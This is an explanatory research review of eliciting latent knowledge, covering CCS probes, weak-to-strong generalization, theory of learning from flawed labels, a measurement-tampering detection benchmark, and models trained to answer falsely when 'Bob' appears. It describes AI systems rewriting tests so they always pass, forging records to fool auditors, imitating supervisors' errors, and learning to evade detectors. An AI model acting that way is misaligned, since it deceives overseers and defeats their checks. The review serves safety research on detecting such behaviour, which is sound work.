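The older results also suggest that linearity wasn't CCS's main limitation. In 2022, a probe trained with labels scored 12.5 points higher than CCS. Both methods were linear and used the same activations, so the difference came from CCS searching without labels.

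The team still used probes in a further set of experiments, training only linear classifiers on the activations of the supervisor and the student and leaving both models unchanged. Accuracy was lower than with finetuning, but the trends were similar and the experiments ran much faster. Bootstrapping and the confidence loss both showed promise with probes before the team tried them with finetuning.

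Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers would finetune a model on weak labels to make the right concept more linear, then find that concept with a simpler method based on probes. Burns and colleagues had used correct labels for the second step. CCS would be an obvious candidate for that step, but they don't report trying it.

Another drawback of finetuning, which accuracy doesn't measure, is that it changes the model. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so whatever it finds was already there. When a finetuned student gives a correct answer, researchers have to work out whether the model already had the knowledge or gained it from the training.

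### What the labels made possible

Even poor labels can settle which of the two groups found by CCS is the true one. Suppose a probe sorts statements with 90 per cent accuracy and a labeler is right 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The labels will then agree with the correct reading of the probe on

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

or 58 per cent of statements, and with the reversed reading on 42 per cent. A few hundred labels would almost always be enough to choose between them.

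Choosing which end of a feature means "true" takes one bit of information, and labels used only for this can do little harm. But they can't be trusted to choose the right feature. A feature for what the model believes and a feature for what a human would say both agree with human labels more than half the time, and the feature for what a human would say will agree more often.

Labels also let researchers study tasks whose answers aren't simply true or false. The CCS paper listed this as an improvement still to be made, and the OpenAI team partly achieved it with chess, where the student has to produce a move. CCS has no obvious way to handle such a task because a chess move has no single opposite.

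The reward modeling task shows why having two opposite answers isn't enough to identify an accurate model. The student gives each response a score, s₁ and s₂, and predicts that people prefer the second with probability σ(s₂ − s₁). Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), swapping the two responses turns a probability of p into 1 − p. Every model of this form therefore satisfies the consistency rule that CCS has to train for, however inaccurate its judgments are. Distinguishing accurate models from inaccurate ones requires labels or some other outside information.

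Finally, researchers gained a common score, the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. They can use it to compare any methods run on the same supervisor, student and task. Burns had no such score in 2022. The score also works for methods that make little use of the weak labels, which matters for deciding how to classify the 2023 paper.

### Is "successor" the right word?

The OpenAI paper cites CCS only once, in a paragraph about knowledge and honesty, among several recent examples of empirical work on ELK. The others are a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements and two studies of honesty in language models. Burns and colleagues describe their own setup as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". On this reading, CCS is one of the methods researchers could test within weak-to-strong generalization, rather than something it replaces.

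The paper also names other precursors, including a large literature on learning from noisy labels and work on student models that learn from a teacher model's answers. Another is "sandwiching", a proposal for testing ways of supervising AI in which less knowledgeable people oversee a model and more knowledgeable people check the results. A reader could follow the whole paper without knowing Burns's earlier work.

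Leike's post instead pairs the work with scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge an AI's work. He writes that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, and he expects to combine them. Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong soon after the OpenAI paper came out, makes the same pairing. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization gets better results from a supervisor who stays weak. Ansh thinks researchers should treat the two as a single research direction and compare their methods directly.

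Ansh also considers models that scheme, meaning they secretly work against their developers, and finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on them. In one proposed test, a "red team" builds models designed to defeat a method. Ansh thinks this would be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internals, because the red team could shape those internals in ways a real scheming model probably couldn't. If so, methods that read activations, as CCS does, may have an advantage over finetuning alone against scheming models.

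These classifications sort methods by how they deal with weak supervision, not by where the ideas came from, so they are compatible with a link to CCS. The documents support calling the 2023 work Burns's next attempt at the question he had asked in 2022, but not a better version of CCS, because CCS is a method and the 2023 work is mainly a way of comparing methods. Anthropic's automated researchers used the two this way in 2026, when they put a CCS probe inside a weak-to-strong method and scored the result on OpenAI's measure. The OpenAI team reported no comparison with CCS in 2023, so its paper gives no evidence that weak labels recover more of what a model knows than CCS would have on the same models.

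## Whether the student learns the truth or learns to imitate its supervisor

Weak labels could in principle be worse than no labels, because training on them rewards a student for repeating its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose people answer 100 yes-no questions, getting 80 right and 20 confidently wrong. A strong model can work out all the right answers and can also predict what people would say. Training might produce a truthful reporter or a human simulator, which answers as a person would. The model might also learn an irrelevant rule, like the CCS probes that followed the word "Banana", and be right about half the time.

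The table shows how many of each reporter's answers would count as errors during training.

| Training signal | Truthful reporter | Human simulator | Irrelevant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency test, no labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct labels for 60 easy questions | 0 | 0 | about 30 |
| Human labels for all 100 questions | 20 | 0 | about 50 |

Without labels, all three reporters pass the consistency check, since each gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Correct labels for easy questions reveal the irrelevant rule's errors, but they don't distinguish the truthful reporter from the simulator, because people also answer those questions correctly. Using human labels for every question penalizes the irrelevant rule more, but it also penalizes the truthful reporter for 20 correct answers where the human labels are wrong.

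The obstacle for CCS is therefore ambiguity, whereas training on human labels gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly. More labels of the same kind would strengthen that incentive. With 1,000 questions, the truthful reporter would appear to make 200 errors, while the simulator would still appear to make none.

However, a student with an incentive to imitate its human supervisor might never learn to do so if the supervisor's mistakes are harder to predict than the right answers. The success of weak-to-strong training therefore depends on how easily the student can learn those mistakes.

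### Signs of imitation in OpenAI's experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI point out that a student with unlimited data should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR (the share of the performance gap it closes) of zero. Their students showed signs of copying even though they had limited data and trained only briefly.

The students began to overfit during their first pass through the data, before they had seen any example twice. Models usually overfit by memorizing examples that they see many times, so these students must have been learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes instead. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, whereas it typically kept rising when the two were closer in size.

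To measure the harm, the researchers used correct labels to find when in training each student did best. Stopping there instead of at the end of training raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modeling. Naive finetuning recovered so little of the gap on reward modeling that 5 points is a sizable gain by comparison. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true performance.

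Stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels, which requires no correct labels, captured only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks. The confidence loss, which lets the student keep its own answers, limited the damage more. For the widest gaps between student and supervisor, it cut the advantage of stopping by correct labels over stopping by weak ones from 15 points to about 5.

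The researchers also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70, so a student that agrees on 80 must share at least 10 of its mistakes. On all three kinds of task, naively trained students agreed with their supervisors often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right.

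The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the weak labels it was trained on.

#### Larger students copied fewer errors

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even without early stopping, although a larger model might be expected to be a better mimic. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble learning to fit smaller models' errors from little data. Earlier researchers had found something similar when they trained one model to reproduce another's predictions.

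This is encouraging, but part of it has a less interesting explanation. On a yes-no question, rejecting a wrong answer is the same as giving the right one. The measure therefore can't distinguish a student that copies a mistake from one that makes the same mistake independently because the question is hard. Larger students would do better on it just by knowing more.

Making imitation harder was not enough to improve results. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end. Several standard methods for limiting how closely a model fits its training data didn't help much either.

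### Why the pattern of errors matters

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when a student can reproduce its supervisor exactly. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor received only some of the activations and the student received all of them, so the student could either copy the supervisor by ignoring the extra activations or use them to do better.

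The student hardly improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random, so that they were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. With these labels, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

Random errors do little harm because nothing about a question indicates whether its label is wrong. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong at random, a student that always gives the right answer will match 70 per cent of new labels, and no other rule can be expected to match more. But if the same number of errors all fall on one recognizable kind of question, a student can match every label by learning to reproduce those errors.

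In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student reached roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the errors were added, which means it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The pattern of errors also made a large difference on the usual language tasks. The researchers created several sets of labels with the same error rate, for example by flipping the labels of the longest questions or of those on which the strong model was least confident. Students learned errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often improved throughout training.

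Human errors are unlikely to be random, because people share misconceptions. They are more likely to follow the kind of learnable pattern that Friedl and colleagues proved optimal systems copy. A weak model's errors probably lie between these two extremes, but it isn't clear that human errors lie in the same place.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial for a language model. They added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the weak labels by repeating one word of the prompt.

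| | Original questions | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PGR with naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| PGR with the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Almost all the improvement over the supervisor disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it too gave poor results in most cases.

CCS failed in a similar situation, when DeepMind's researchers added Alice's opinion to film reviews and the probes followed it. The CCS loss did not favor Alice's opinion over the truth, so the outcome depended on which was easier to find in the activations. In OpenAI's experiment, the training rewarded students for repeating the supervisor's opinion, which was also easy to find.

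The confidence loss couldn't prevent this because it only weakens the incentive to imitate. Suppose the right answer is "true" but the weak label is 0, meaning "false". At the highest weight OpenAI used, a student that leans towards "true" trains towards a target of 0.75. Its loss on this question can't fall below about 0.56, because cross-entropy can reach zero only when the target is 0 or 1. A student that leans towards "false" has a target of 0, so its loss can fall to zero.

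A student that imitates its supervisor therefore still gets the better score. The confidence loss can preserve a student's existing disagreements with its supervisor, but it doesn't help if the student copies the supervisor's labels from the start.

#### Future models may be better mimics

Burns and colleagues call the worry behind this experiment "imitation saliency". A superhuman model that has learned from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think. It may already have a representation of the human answer, which finetuning on human labels would only have to select. OpenAI's strong students did not start with such a representation of their supervisors' answers, because nothing in their pretraining taught them to predict the answers of a small language model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their results look better than they should.

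Copying a word from the prompt is easier than working out what a person would believe, so a PGR of 0.002 is probably too pessimistic a forecast. But predicting human beliefs may be nearly as easy as copying for a model trained on most of what people have written. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results hold when human third-graders supervise the strongest models. This would at least replace a small model's errors with human ones. However, adults know the answers to most questions that puzzle a third-grader, so the pretraining text probably contains those answers.

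### When disagreement is a good sign

Theorists have tried to work out when a student can improve on its labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Here each error is the average squared difference from the truth, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

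Suppose two photographs show the same 10-metre tower. The supervisor doesn't notice that it is the same tower and estimates 8 metres from one photograph and 14 from the other. The student recognizes the tower, so it has to give a single answer for both. The answer that best fits the two estimates is their average, 11 metres.

| | Estimates | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor compared with the truth | 8 and 14, truth 10 | (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 |
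| Student compared with the supervisor | 11 and 11, labels 8 and 14 | (9 + 9) / 2 = 9 |
| Student compared with the truth | 11 and 11, truth 10 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |

The student's error is 10 − 9 = 1, which matches the formula. The student improved on its supervisor because its own knowledge kept it from fitting the labels exactly. A student able to treat the photographs separately could have answered 8 and 14, agreeing with the supervisor and improving nothing. Recognizing the tower also wouldn't help if the supervisor had said 13 metres both times, because the student could fit that mistake perfectly.

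The proof has the same geometry as Pythagoras's theorem. The functions the student could learn form a set, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor's answers. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the chosen function to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

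This relies on several assumptions:

- The answers are numbers and the loss is the squared difference.
- The set is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn. This holds if researchers train only the last linear layer, but not in general if they finetune the whole model.
- The student could represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the function that fits the supervisor's answers best.

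Charikar and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result for students that can only come close to the truth and that train on a limited number of labels. In experiments with artificial data and with predictions of molecular properties such as solubility, the student's improvement over its supervisor was almost equal to the disagreement between them.

Disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if the student has the better representation of the problem. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the stronger one supervised, disagreement matched the student's loss in accuracy instead. The larger model was not always the stronger one, since the smaller network learned a better representation when there was very little data to learn it from. Anyone using disagreement to judge a student without correct labels would therefore first have to know which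 of the two models had the better representation of the task.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to classification, which is closer to OpenAI's language tasks. It replaces the squared difference with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in classification, the student's improvement over its supervisor can't exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. If disagreement falls from 0.04 to 0.01, this limit halves. Training on weak labels is designed to reduce disagreement, so a student that fits them too closely loses its chance to outperform the supervisor.

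Yao and colleagues also proved that a student's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, approaches the supervisor's as the two models agree more. A student that closely imitates people who are confidently wrong would therefore be as badly calibrated as they are.

### Why a student might be unable to fit the errors

In the tower example, the student can't fit its supervisor's mistakes because it recognizes that two cases are the same. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops this idea for classification. Its example is a crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

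A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly using only those two words. It will then copy every mistake the supervisor makes and have no basis for classifying the unlabeled reviews. A student that represents the meaning of a review may not be able to fit the labels perfectly. For example, the supervisor would wrongly label "It's incredible how dull this film is" as positive but correctly label "It's horrible how dull this film is" as negative. A student that gives both sentences the same answer has to contradict one of the labels. If most such labels are right, it will fit them best by giving the right answer to both.

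Lang and colleagues call two texts neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. (The theory also allows other definitions.) Their limit on the student's error among labeled texts of one true class has roughly this form:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + instability

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, and c measures how widely the correctly labeled texts connect to wrongly labeled neighbours. Instability grows with the share of texts for which the student gives different answers to neighbours. With c at zero, the formula only implies that the student's error can't exceed its disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error, which is true of any classifier. A higher c lowers the limit, which can fall below α.

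They tested this on IMDb film reviews with a linear classifier applied to the output of SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

| True class of the review | Wrong labels | c | Student's errors on labeled reviews | Student's errors on unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
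| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

As the theory predicted, the student corrected most of the wrong labels for negative reviews but didn't improve on the labels for positive ones. A tighter version of the formula gave a limit of 5 per cent for negative reviews, well under the labels' error rate, and 37 per cent for positive ones. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews it had seen no labels for. These results come from only one dataset with a simple supervisor, and the researchers could only estimate c, because finding its exact value would take too much computation.

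The theory is less reassuring about the mistakes at issue in ELK. After the hidden theft in the SmartVault, people will say that the diamond is still there however the question is worded, so paraphrases provide no correct labels to counter the wrong one. The student would need a case that it treats as equivalent but people judge correctly, perhaps the same theft filmed from an angle the thief left uncovered. If people are wrong about every equivalent case, as when the supervisor says 13 metres for both photographs, the student can fit their answers and still treat the cases as equivalent.

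### Drawing out a feature that the model already has

Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels work by making more salient a concept the student already has. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for small two-layer neural networks. They followed the student's parameters through many steps of gradient descent, whereas most earlier theory treated the student's representations as fixed or left out the details of training.

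In their model, a task depends on one direction in the space of inputs. Pretraining has taught the student which subspace, or smaller region of that space, contains the direction, but not the direction itself. This is like knowing that an arrow lies flat on a table without knowing which way it points. A supervisor that specializes in the task then scores inputs drawn mostly from the subspace. Training on a transformed version of those scores turns the student's neurons towards the right direction.

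Prior knowledge makes this much faster. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, training takes at most about s^(3/2) steps, where s is the subspace's dimension, regardless of the size of the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, suitable neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) with the right direction in 10,000 steps. Neurons for a second task stayed at about 1.

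Ordinary training on correct labels did worse in this simulation. After 20 million steps it hadn't finished learning the target task, and many neurons for the second task had turned towards the first task. But this training drew inputs from the whole space and used the labels without the transformation, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. Awano and Suzuki note that other methods using correct labels could probably avoid the forgetting.

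The result supports the idea that weak labels can bring out knowledge a model already partly has, but it gives little evidence about whether the student avoids its supervisor's mistakes. The proof assumes that the supervisor is already close to the right direction, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will get any closer. The student does better than the supervisor because it keeps other abilities that the specialized supervisor lacks. The proof also covers only the directions that the neurons learn, not the accuracy of the student's final answers.

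### A case against training directly on weak labels

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) also treat the problem as drawing out latent knowledge, but they conclude that naive finetuning does this poorly. They describe a strong model as a mixture of concepts, or ways of responding. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept but makes mistakes.

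In one example, the concept is talking like a pirate. A small model, asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne, but it was Paul Newman. Researchers would like the strong model to learn the style and ignore the error.

In a simple linear version of this setup, they proved a lower limit on the error that remains after naive finetuning. Leaving out a further term that is never negative, it is

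expected error ≥ (1 / (1 + η))² × B₁ + (η / (1 + η))² × B₂

B₁ is the supervisor's systematic error, and B₂ is the error of the untrained student, which can state the facts but doesn't do so in pirate speech. η measures how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. If η is 0, the student takes on all of the supervisor's systematic error. If η is very large, it hardly learns the new concept. At values in between, it keeps some of both errors. At η = 1, for instance, the error is at least a quarter of B₁ plus a quarter of B₂, no matter how many labels are collected.

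This is compatible with the proof by Charikar and colleagues that a student trained on weak labels never does worse than its supervisor and often does better. Their student improves to the extent that it can't represent the supervisor's mistakes, whereas the student here can represent them perfectly, so with η at 0 and enough data it becomes a copy of its supervisor. OpenAI's experiments with linear classifiers showed the same contrast between errors that a student could reproduce and errors that it couldn't.

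Somerstep and colleagues propose a method called refinement. They put some of the supervisor's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, and the strong model, not yet finetuned, writes new answers to the remaining questions. They then finetune it on those new answers. When the examples were in pirate speech, GPT-3.5 also used pirate speech to answer that Paul Newman had played the part it was asked about.

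They compared refinement with two of OpenAI's methods on 100 questions from TruthfulQA. GPT-4o-mini was the student, Llama 2 7B was the supervisor, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Bootstrapping taught the student the style but also the supervisor's errors. The substitute for the confidence loss preserved the student's factual accuracy but mostly failed to teach it the style. The researchers couldn't change the loss for OpenAI's models, so the substitute trained the student on both its own answer and the supervisor's answer to each question. The result is therefore only a rough guide to how the real confidence loss would perform.

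In mathematics, naive finetuning often made GPT-3.5 substantially less accurate than it was before training, while refinement made it more accurate. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refinement. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model before this training, a comparison that PGR leaves out. However, their students had already been finetuned extensively as chat assistants, so they had more ability that further training could damage than OpenAI's students, which had only been pretrained.

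OpenAI's results give refinement some indirect support. When Burns and colleagues put weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning on them, the largest students did about as well as naively finetuned ones, or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally beat both methods.

Somerstep and colleagues also proved that, as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the strong model becomes overwhelmingly likely to infer the right concept despite errors in the examples. The proof assumes that the supervisor's answers resemble the right concept and none of the model's other concepts. That is reasonable for the pirate persona, since a wrong answer about Billy the Kid doesn't suggest some other persona.

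It is much less reasonable for human labels. A model that has learned from human text may well have a concept of "what a person would say". If the prompt includes questions that people get wrong, the human labels fit this concept better than the truth. If it includes only easy questions, the labels fit both equally well, so they again don't distinguish the truthful reporter from the human simulator.

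## Datasets where the truth and the supervisor's answer come apart

To tell a truthful reporter from an imitator, researchers need questions on which the two would give different answers, and they need to know which is right. Most benchmarks make this difficult. When one of OpenAI's student models got the same question wrong as its supervisor, it might have copied the mistake or made it independently. In 2023 two groups built datasets where they knew both the true answer and the misleading one for every question.

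### Faking every measurement at once

People often judge an AI's work by indirect measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. In measurement tampering, an AI interferes with several of these measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

The problem resembles the hidden theft in the SmartVault, and Christiano returned to it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up to the original report.

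*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for studying cases where the truth and the supervisor's answer differ. Fabien Roger had published his criticisms of CCS five months earlier.

In the dataset closest to the original story, each example is a short Python program. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run code that can add, remove or replace items. Three measurements then check the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

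| What the code does | Diamond still there? | Shine | Hardness | Printed contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the vault | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The robber takes the diamond | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rigs the other two checks, then the robber takes the diamond | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

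Roger and colleagues call the last case a fake positive, and the first and third cases real positives. The measurements are the same in all three, so a model that only has to predict measurements can give all three the same answer.

The researchers wrote 105 templates for the actions. They built 5,000 trusted programs from the 29 easy templates, which never make all the measurements pass when the diamond is gone, so the measurements serve as trusted labels on these programs. As in the SmartVault, the trusted examples include no successful hidden theft. Another 20,000 programs also use the harder templates. Of these, 40 per cent are real positives and 10 per cent are fake positives, but the detection methods can't use the labels that distinguish them.

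### Looking for evidence of tampering

Roger and colleagues first finetuned a code model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements. They hoped that predicting them well would require the model to compute whether the diamond was there. If so, a probe might be able to read this from the model's activations. But the activations would also contain a direction for "all the measurements pass", and a probe trained on the trusted programs could detect that instead of the diamond.

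Their best method avoids this problem by using failed attempts at tampering. If the shine check passes but the hardness check fails, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish programs with inconsistent measurements from trusted programs, then applied it to programs that passed every check. They hoped the model would represent successful and failed tampering similarly.

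They evaluated each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The probe for evidence of tampering reached 0.93. Another probe reached 0.91. It distinguishes trusted positives from untrusted ones, which should expose the fakes if they are the untrusted examples that look least like trusted ones.

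The ceiling was a probe trained on the correct labels. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods came to it. When they discuss the diamond results, they say every method fell well short, but in their summary they say four methods nearly matched it. Either way, the methods recovered much information that the measurements alone couldn't provide.

A method called exclusion finetuning scored 0.89 on the diamond programs. It keeps training the model on the individual measurements, but leaves out the overall verdict for untrusted programs that pass every check. This is meant to preserve the connection from "the diamond is there" to the verdict while weakening the connection from tampering to the verdict. That explanation is probably wrong, because a version that also left out the individual measurements for those programs scored 0.90.

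The other datasets were harder. One contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to make a profit. In some stories, the AI plans to fool the auditor with a fake bank website and forged records. The probe for evidence of tampering did better than the other methods on this dataset, but scored far below a nearly perfect ceiling. It also fell short on a dataset about rewritten texts. On a dataset about whether programs are correct or merely pass their tests, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in the last two datasets, which makes them less realistic and removes the evidence their best method relies on.

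The probe stopped working on a variant of the stories dataset in which the researchers added a passage to each story saying whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. They think the probe may have learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether tampering had occurred. This is close to the human simulator, since it concerns what a person would see. Training a whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with some versions reaching 0.90 to 0.95.

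The benchmark also doesn't include an AI that is trying to deceive anyone. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering in the diamond programs themselves and had GPT-4 write it into the stories. They didn't train a model to tamper or to avoid detection. It is also unclear how much of the detectors' success depends on knowledge the model had before finetuning. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the detectors did about as well, which suggests that the model had mostly learned patterns in this dataset.

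### Is tampering an easier problem?

When OpenAI's paper on weak supervisors came out in December 2023, Greenblatt and others who had built the benchmark responded with *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. They argue that the measurements are a kind of weak supervisor that would be right if nobody interfered. Researchers then only need to detect interference and don't have to worry about innocent mistakes, such as a labeler misunderstanding a hard question.

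They give two reasons why this might be easier than the general problem. The first is that failed tampering may leave evidence. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage won't match, whereas an AI that fails to protect the diamond will leave both cameras showing an empty pedestal. The second is that a model that predicts the measurements might represent real and faked agreement differently, even though its predictions are the same. Measurements normally agree because the diamond is there, but after successful tampering they agree because something has faked each of them.

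By contrast, CCS and OpenAI's confidence loss both rely on truth being especially salient, and Greenblatt and his co-authors doubt that it will be in models trained on human text. OpenAI also found no technique that reliably improved results, which Greenblatt and his co-authors count as some evidence against a general solution.

The argument is a good reason to study tampering separately, but its assumptions are uncertain. A model may represent successful and failed tampering quite differently, and some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. According to the post, nobody has defined measurement tampering precisely enough to determine whether a given dataset has the right structure. The benchmark's results support the argument mainly on the two datasets that its creators think have this structure.

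Most of the objections in the comments concern what happens when developers use a detector in training. One commenter thought that detecting bad behaviour was less than 5 per cent of the problem, and that the rest was making an AI that doesn't behave badly. Another argued that penalizing detected tampering also trains an AI to avoid detection, which a smart enough AI would eventually find more rewarding than behaving well. Those who replied hoped that tampering would be clearly different from ordinary success in the AI's internal computation, in which case a detector might continue to work as the AI becomes more capable.

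One commenter doubted that the difference is so clear. They argued that manipulating users to get high ratings differs only in degree from pleasing them, and that training discourages an AI from distinguishing sharply between the two. They thought cruder tampering, such as directly changing the reward, shouldn't arise if training starts from good behaviour, and that if it does, developers should shut the system down instead of adjusting it. The reply was that training for results has to let an AI try unusual strategies, and that it would be hard to let it find creative solutions without also letting it find ways to tamper.

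Another suggestion was to ask a language model whether a high score was deserved. The replies granted that this might work even for quite powerful models. But people may be unable to check the answers in some areas, such as the design of new proteins, and ELK methods are needed for those cases. The benchmark's experiments cannot settle the dispute about training, because its datasets are fixed and do not adapt to the detector.

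### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI and the University of Washington trained the model itself to give misleading answers. They finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears. This Alice is unrelated to the film expert in DeepMind's experiments. They trained eight of these "quirky" models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96.

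In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "31 + 42 = 83", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Bob's mistakes therefore follow a pattern, as a human supervisor's probably would.

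Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. For instance, additions are harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger, and questions about cities are harder when the city is small. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard.

The main test trains a probe only on Alice's easy questions, which stand in for questions people can check, and then applies it to Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, a probe for the truth and a probe for what the model is about to answer work equally well, because the model answers correctly for Alice. The two probes give different answers on Bob's questions, where the model answers untruthfully. The test therefore changes both the difficulty of the questions and the truthfulness of the model's answers.

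The table shows the share of a performance gap that each method recovered, a measure loosely modeled on OpenAI's PGR. The floor is how well a probe trained to predict Bob's answers identifies the truth, which averaged 0.53 AUROC. The ceiling is how well a probe trained on correct labels does on Alice's hard questions, which averaged 0.87. All the methods in the table use contrast pairs, and the middle column shows the main test.

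| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained with labels | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation within pairs | 54% | 36% |

The ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, although it was trained only on easy questions with truthful answers. When difficulty did not change between training and testing, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions recovered about 98 per cent of it, so the models retained almost all of their knowledge while giving Bob's answers.

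The ordinary probe's success doesn't seem to depend on whether a model needs the right answer to produce Bob's. In the addition dataset, a model presumably has to work out the true sum before changing its first digit as Bob does, and the probe recovered 81 per cent of the gap. Bob's rule about negation words requires no knowledge of the right answer, yet the probe recovered 86 per cent there.

Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say, so a probe on the last layer could have given Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. They could make this choice using only the kind of questions they had trained the probe on.

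### What the missing labels were worth

When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 per cent of the gap. But people can label those questions, and the purpose of training without labels is to use questions that people can't check. When the training data included such questions, CCS recovered only 15 per cent. The simpler method's result also fell, but by less. Mallen and colleagues conclude that neither method benefited directly from being unsupervised.

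A likely reason for the fall is that Bob's answers pass the consistency test just as the truth does. On Alice's easy questions, there is probably no competing set of answers that also passes.

The two unlabeled methods still had an advantage. When Mallen and colleagues used them to train probes on Alice's easy questions, the probes rarely followed Bob's answers, whichever layer they used. These probes' performance on Alice's questions also predicted their performance on Bob's well, which was much less true of probes trained with labels. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency.

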